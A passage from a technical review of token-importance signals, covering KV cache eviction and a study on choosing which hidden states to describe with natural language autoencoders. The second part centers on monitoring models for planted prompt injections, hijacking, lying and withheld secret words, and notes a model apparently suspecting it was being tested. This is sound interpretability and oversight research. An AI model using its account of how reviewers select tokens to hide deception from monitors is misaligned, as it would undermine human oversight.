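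The ranking also depends on whether the model has already seen the question when it discards tokens. SnapKV rates tokens by the attention they receive from the end of the input. In the fact-finding test from the table, it scored 7.7% when the question came after compression and 23.0% when the question came before. A key's length doesn't depend on a later question, so the length rule can't favour the tokens that answer it.

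Value length has worked better as one factor in a score. *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression* (2026) reports results for Qwen3-8B on RULER with texts of about 4,000 tokens. With half of the cache removed, Expected Attention scored 92.4, compared with 94.7 for the full cache, 93.6 for the paper's own method and 76.2 for SnapKV. With 90% removed, it scored 63.1, behind three of the five other methods. Luo and colleagues found that its average was below that of the best trivial method, though they used other models and longer texts. *KVzap* (2026) attributes some of Expected Attention's apparent gains on LongBench to unusual results on a single task.

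The best recent methods don't rank tokens by vector length alone. *KVzap* reports beating 15 other methods on RULER. The comparison in *The Gating Mechanism of KV Cache Eviction* (2026) no longer includes key length. In it, IndexMem++ scored 91.75 on Qwen3-4B with half of the cache removed, compared with 92.41 for the full cache, 73.72 for KeyDiff and 54.24 for SnapKV.

### When other tokens hold the same information

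A token the model needed can still be safe to discard later. In most of these tests, the model reads the whole text before it discards anything, so attention has already moved information from each token to later ones. In "the film was not good", the hidden state of "good" may already include the negation. Discarding the key and value of "not" might then not change the model's answer, even though deleting the word from the input could reverse it.

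Repetition has the same effect, as when an experimenter deletes one of two words that give the same clue. *R-KV* (2025) combines attention with a measure of redundancy to decide which tokens of a reasoning model's output to discard. Devoto, Jeblick and Jégou also suggest that redundancy explains why most methods lost little accuracy on mathematics problems when they halved the cache. In *EchoPress* (2026), Qwen3-8B's score on RULER fell only from 87.88 to 86.98 when a method called KVzip removed 75% of the cache for texts of about 32,000 tokens, but this doesn't show that three quarters of the text was unimportant.

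Many of these rules also rank tokens separately in each head. Llama-2-7B stores 1,024 key-value pairs for every token, and a rule may discard only some of them. The tests therefore measure whether a particular head will need to read a token again, which is a narrower question than whether the token matters to the text or the answer.

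## Activation size compared with other signals for choosing positions to inspect

Some methods for reading hidden states are too slow to run on every token, so reviewers need a quick way to choose which states to examine. Importance scores can help with this choice. *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina et al., 2026) compared vector length with a dozen other signals for this purpose.

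*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a slow method that uses two language models to translate a hidden state into words. One model writes a short description of the hidden state, and the other reconstructs the hidden state from the description alone. Training rewards accurate reconstruction, so the description has to capture much of the information in the hidden state.

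For Anthropic's Claude models, describing one token takes about 500 tokens of text, and the researchers consider it impractical to describe every token of a text longer than about 10,000 tokens. Choosing tokens at random can miss relevant passages. The researchers described 50 random tokens from each response to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. In one scenario, the descriptions revealed this suspicion less often than the model's written reasoning did, apparently because the relevant passage was a small part of a response thousands of tokens long.

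In this setting, a token is important if its description is relevant to what the reviewer is looking for, even if the token doesn't affect the output. For example, a description could reveal a planted instruction that the model goes on to ignore.

### 4.7 million descriptions

Torrielli and colleagues used four open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters and four datasets. In two datasets, someone plants instructions in the input to take control of the model. In the other two, the model conceals something by lying or by withholding a secret word. The lying dataset covers only two models, so there are 14 model-dataset pairs.

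The researchers described all 4.7 million tokens at one layer about two thirds of the way through each model. Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then answered a yes-or-no question about each description, such as whether it indicates an instruction hidden in the user's data. It received only the description and the question. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that descriptions often get details wrong, though their themes are more reliable, so a description can count as relevant without being accurate. No person or second model checked the answers.

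The labels make sense for some datasets. In the first dataset with planted instructions, relevant descriptions were 13 to 66 times as common inside the planted text as elsewhere in the same message. In the secret-word dataset, 88% to 93% of the relevant descriptions contained the secret word.

The labels are much weaker for the other dataset with planted instructions, which consists of attempts to hijack a model. There, 68% to 86% of all descriptions counted as relevant, and the share was lower in transcripts where the attack succeeded. The question was whether the model was following an instruction from the input, so the answer could also be "yes" when the model was obeying its legitimate instructions.

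### Signals from predictions, attention and activations

The study tested 13 signals, all of which come from a single run of the model. Two of them concern the length of the hidden state *h*ₜ at position *t*:

relative length = ‖*h*ₜ‖ / median ‖*h*ₛ‖, outlier share = Σ_{k∈S} *h*ₜ,ₖ² / ‖*h*ₜ‖²

The median is over a batch of positions *s*, so relative length and plain length rank the tokens within a batch identically. The set *S* contains the outlier dimensions, whose typical size is more than ten times the median across all dimensions. The outlier share is the fraction of the squared length that comes from these dimensions.

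Vector length and outlier share can rank positions differently. Suppose a vector has one outlier entry of 10 and 100 other entries of 1. Its length is 14.1 and its outlier share is 0.5. If the other entries are 2 instead, the length rises to 22.4 but the outlier share falls to 0.2.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescale every hidden state to a fixed length before a model describes it. The description can therefore depend on the outlier share, which rescaling leaves unchanged, but not directly on the original length.

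The table covers seven of the 13 signals. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token, and entropy measures how spread out the model's probabilities for the next token are. The first column of numbers gives the average AUROC over the 14 pairs when the researchers choose, for each pair, whether to rank high or low values first. The second column averages the same published results with high values always ranked first.

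| Signal | Source | Direction chosen for each pair | High values always first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surprisal | predictions | 0.546 | 0.544 |
| Entropy | predictions | 0.585 | 0.538 |
| Disagreement between heads | attention | 0.584 | 0.478 |
| Attention away from both the first tokens and the supplied context | attention | 0.572 | 0.564 |
| Relative length | activations | 0.618 | 0.527 |
| Outlier share | activations | 0.647 | 0.533 |
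| Change from the previous token, without outlier dimensions | activations | 0.634 | 0.556 |

When the direction is chosen for each pair, an activation signal is the best single signal in 11 of the 14 pairs, and an attention signal is best in the other three. Most signals are still weak, with a median AUROC of 0.584 and a maximum of 0.796.

The advantage of activation signals depends on knowing whether to inspect high or low values first. When high values always come first, the five activation signals average between 0.51 and 0.56, about the same as surprisal.

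The study didn't test the length of the activation vector with its outlier dimensions removed. That test would have been useful because a few dimensions account for most of the length at the layers it examined. The change from the previous token, which excludes those dimensions, was also the best signal in five pairs.

### A direction that depends on task and model

The table shows the AUROC of relative length for each pair. Below 0.5, shorter vectors go with relevance.

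| Dataset | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planted instructions | 0.359 | 0.603 | 0.618 | 0.345 |
| Hijacking attempts | 0.517 | 0.719 | 0.671 | 0.642 |
| Lying | – | – | 0.556 | 0.382 |
| Secret word | 0.381 | 0.483 | 0.416 | 0.690 |

Relative length scores below 0.5 in six pairs, although one of those scores, 0.483, is not significantly different from chance. In Llama, long vectors go with relevant descriptions of the secret word but with irrelevant descriptions in the planted-instruction dataset. The direction of this relationship also differs between models on the same task, so a reviewer would need labelled examples for each combination of model and task before using length.

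The relationship between entropy and relevance also reverses between tasks, but more predictably. In all four models, relevant positions tended to have low entropy for planted instructions and high entropy for the secret word. Torrielli and colleagues explain that a planted instruction is fluent text, which is easy to predict, while a model's predictions are uncertain at the points where a withheld word would appear. They offer no comparable explanation for activation length.

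A possible reason is that a vector's length contains little information about any particular topic. In *A Geometric Account of Activation Steering through Angle-Norm Decomposition*, Aparin and Gaintseva (2026) trained simple classifiers to detect truthfulness, sentiment and toxicity from the hidden states of seven models. Classifiers given only a vector's length stayed near chance, while those given vectors rescaled to length 1 did about as well as those given the original vectors. These classifiers compared whole examples rather than tokens within a text, so this is only indirect evidence about choosing tokens.

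Relative length was the best signal only for Gemma-3-12B on the hijacking attempts, where the labels are weakest. Its AUROC there was 0.719 when the tokens of all transcripts were ranked together, but averaged 0.523 within single transcripts.

For example, suppose one transcript has two relevant tokens with activation vectors of length 7 and 8, and an irrelevant one of length 7.5. Another has a relevant token of length 2 and irrelevant ones of length 1 and 3. The AUROC is 0.5 within each transcript but 0.67 when all six tokens are ranked together, because the first transcript has both longer vectors and a larger share of relevant tokens. The higher pooled AUROC doesn't help a reviewer choose tokens within either transcript.

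### Position and role in the chat

Torrielli and colleagues also tested a ranking that doesn't require running the model. It uses a token's position and its role in the chat, such as whether it belongs to the system's instructions, a user message, the reply or the markers between them. They trained a logistic regression on labelled transcripts to learn which of these features go with relevant descriptions, then tested it on other transcripts.

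This structure baseline had AUROCs from 0.649 to 0.943 and beat the best single signal in 12 of the 14 pairs, all except the two Gemma models on the hijacking attempts. Position alone did much worse, with AUROCs from 0.505 to 0.730 when scored in the better direction, so most of the baseline's success comes from information about the parts of the chat.

The baseline uses labels more extensively than the other signals do, because its regression learns a separate weight for every role, while labels only determine which of two directions each signal takes. The researchers argue that this gives the baseline no advantage, since both methods use labels. The baseline also benefits from datasets that always put the threat in the same part of the conversation. It might do worse if an attacker could put instructions anywhere.

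Activation length carries some information that a token's role and position don't. Among tokens with the same role and roughly the same position, its average AUROC was 0.612, almost the same as the 0.618 without that restriction. The researchers didn't test a ranking that combines all three, which would show whether length is worth adding.

### Good rankings with a bad first choice

AUROC measures the quality of a whole ranking, but a reviewer who reads only a few descriptions sees only the top of it. Suppose 20 of a transcript's 100 tokens are relevant, and a signal ranks one irrelevant token first and all 20 relevant ones next. The AUROC is 0.99, yet a reviewer who reads only the first description learns nothing useful.

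Similarly, in the study, relevant descriptions were uncommon in ten of the 14 pairs, and in seven of those ten, the best signal's first choice was never relevant. The table shows how often the first choice was relevant in six of these pairs and in the one pair where relative length was the best signal.

| Dataset and model | Best single signal (AUROC) | Random choice | Best signal | Two signals | Chat structure |
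|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret word, Qwen2.5-7B | outlier share (0.796) | 21.2% | 0% | 59.4% | 54.2% |
| Secret word, Gemma-3-12B | outlier share (0.681) | 27.6% | 0% | 1.0% | 33.3% |
| Secret word, Gemma-3-27B | outlier share (0.651) | 30.0% | 0% | 62.5% | 44.8% |
| Secret word, Llama-3.3-70B | change from previous token (0.723) | 16.2% | 0% | 77.1% | 95.8% |
| Lying, Gemma-3-27B | head disagreement (0.717) | 1.0% | 0% | 2.1% | 28.6% |
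| Lying, Llama-3.3-70B | head disagreement (0.682) | 2.3% | 0% | 0.2% | 37.7% |
| Hijacking, Gemma-3-12B | relative length (0.719) | 84.9% | 6.5% | 98.1% | 99.0% |

Outlier share, in the first row, has the highest AUROC of any single signal in the study. However, its top-ranked token was not relevant in any transcript, because that token is one with massive activations. The tokens ranked just below it were relevant much more often, and 54% of the top eight were relevant.

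Head disagreement failed on the lying dataset for a related reason. Relevant positions there tend to have low disagreement, but disagreement is lowest at the first token, which can attend only to itself. Massive activations probably also explain the last row. Picking the longest vector in each transcript would have found a relevant description far less often than picking at random.

### Combining two signals

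The researchers combined signals by converting each one to ranks from 0 to 1, reversing the ranks where low values went with relevance, and taking a weighted average of two signals. Three choices of weights gave 234 combinations. For each of the 14 pairs, the best combination ranked tokens within unseen transcripts better than the best single signal, by 0.005 to 0.194.

For Gemma-3-27B on the secret word, the best combination gave equal weight to outlier share and relative length. Relevant tokens tended to have large outlier shares and short vectors, so the score averages the outlier-share rank and one minus the length rank. A token with massive activations has both the largest outlier share and the longest vector, so it scores ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = 0.5. A token with an outlier-share rank of 0.9 and a length rank of 0.3 scores ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.7 = 0.8 and ranks above it. Including length therefore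 removes outliers from the top of the ranking, which is probably why the first choice went from never being relevant to being relevant in 62.5% of transcripts, although the AUROC rose only from 0.651 to 0.771.

Combining signals didn't help everywhere. For Gemma-3-12B on the secret word, the first position chosen was relevant only 1% of the time even with two signals. Combinations also had mixed results on a model that wasn't used to choose them. Compared with a single signal chosen the same way, they raised the average AUROC within transcripts by 0.146 for planted instructions but lowered it by 0.075 for the secret word.

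The best combinations of signals had a higher AUROC than the structure baseline in six of the 14 pairs, but the baseline was usually better at the top of the ranking. When each method chose eight descriptions per transcript, an average of 49% of the baseline's choices were relevant in the ten pairs where relevant descriptions were uncommon, compared with 39% for combined signals and 19% for random choice.

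A reviewer may need only one relevant description per transcript. When the structure baseline chose 5% of the tokens, it found one 99.5% as often as describing every token did for planted instructions, and 95.8% as often for the secret word. Random choice reached 76.1% and 59.4%. On the lying dataset, where the evidence is spread over the conversation, the structure baseline reached 81.3%. The transcripts were short, with median lengths of 74 to 264 tokens, so these percentages may not apply to long transcripts, where choosing tokens matters most.

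### Scores for a particular topic

An activation vector's length is the same whatever a reviewer is looking for. *Model Internals Speak Volumes* (Dimofte, Bau and colleagues, 2026) proposes a score called loudness, which depends on the topic and does not measure vector length.

The first step is to estimate how small changes to a hidden state at a given layer affect the final hidden state, averaged over many texts. This gives a matrix that converts the hidden state into a form the output layer can use. The output layer then assigns a probability to every word, and a topic's loudness is the logarithm of the total probability of words about it. If "left" gets 0.03, "right" gets 0.02 and all other direction words together get 0.05, the loudness of direction is log 0.10, or −2.3. The calculation includes the model's final normalization, so doubling the hidden state's length doesn't change loudness.

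The researchers tested the score on two models that reason about how to move through a grid. They trained classifiers at random positions to predict the model's next move from a hidden state. Chance accuracy was 25%. For GPT-OSS-20B, a simple classifier was 65.5% accurate at other random positions and 75.1% accurate at the highest-scoring ones. For Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, accuracy rose from 34.7% to 43.2%. Accuracy still increased with the score after they excluded direction words and the two tokens on either side of each.

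By contrast, the loudness of words about the grid's layout did not consistently predict where the classifiers could read the next move. The study, which Dimofte and colleagues call work in progress, covers one environment and only one topic that the classifiers could read well. It did not compare loudness with vector length.
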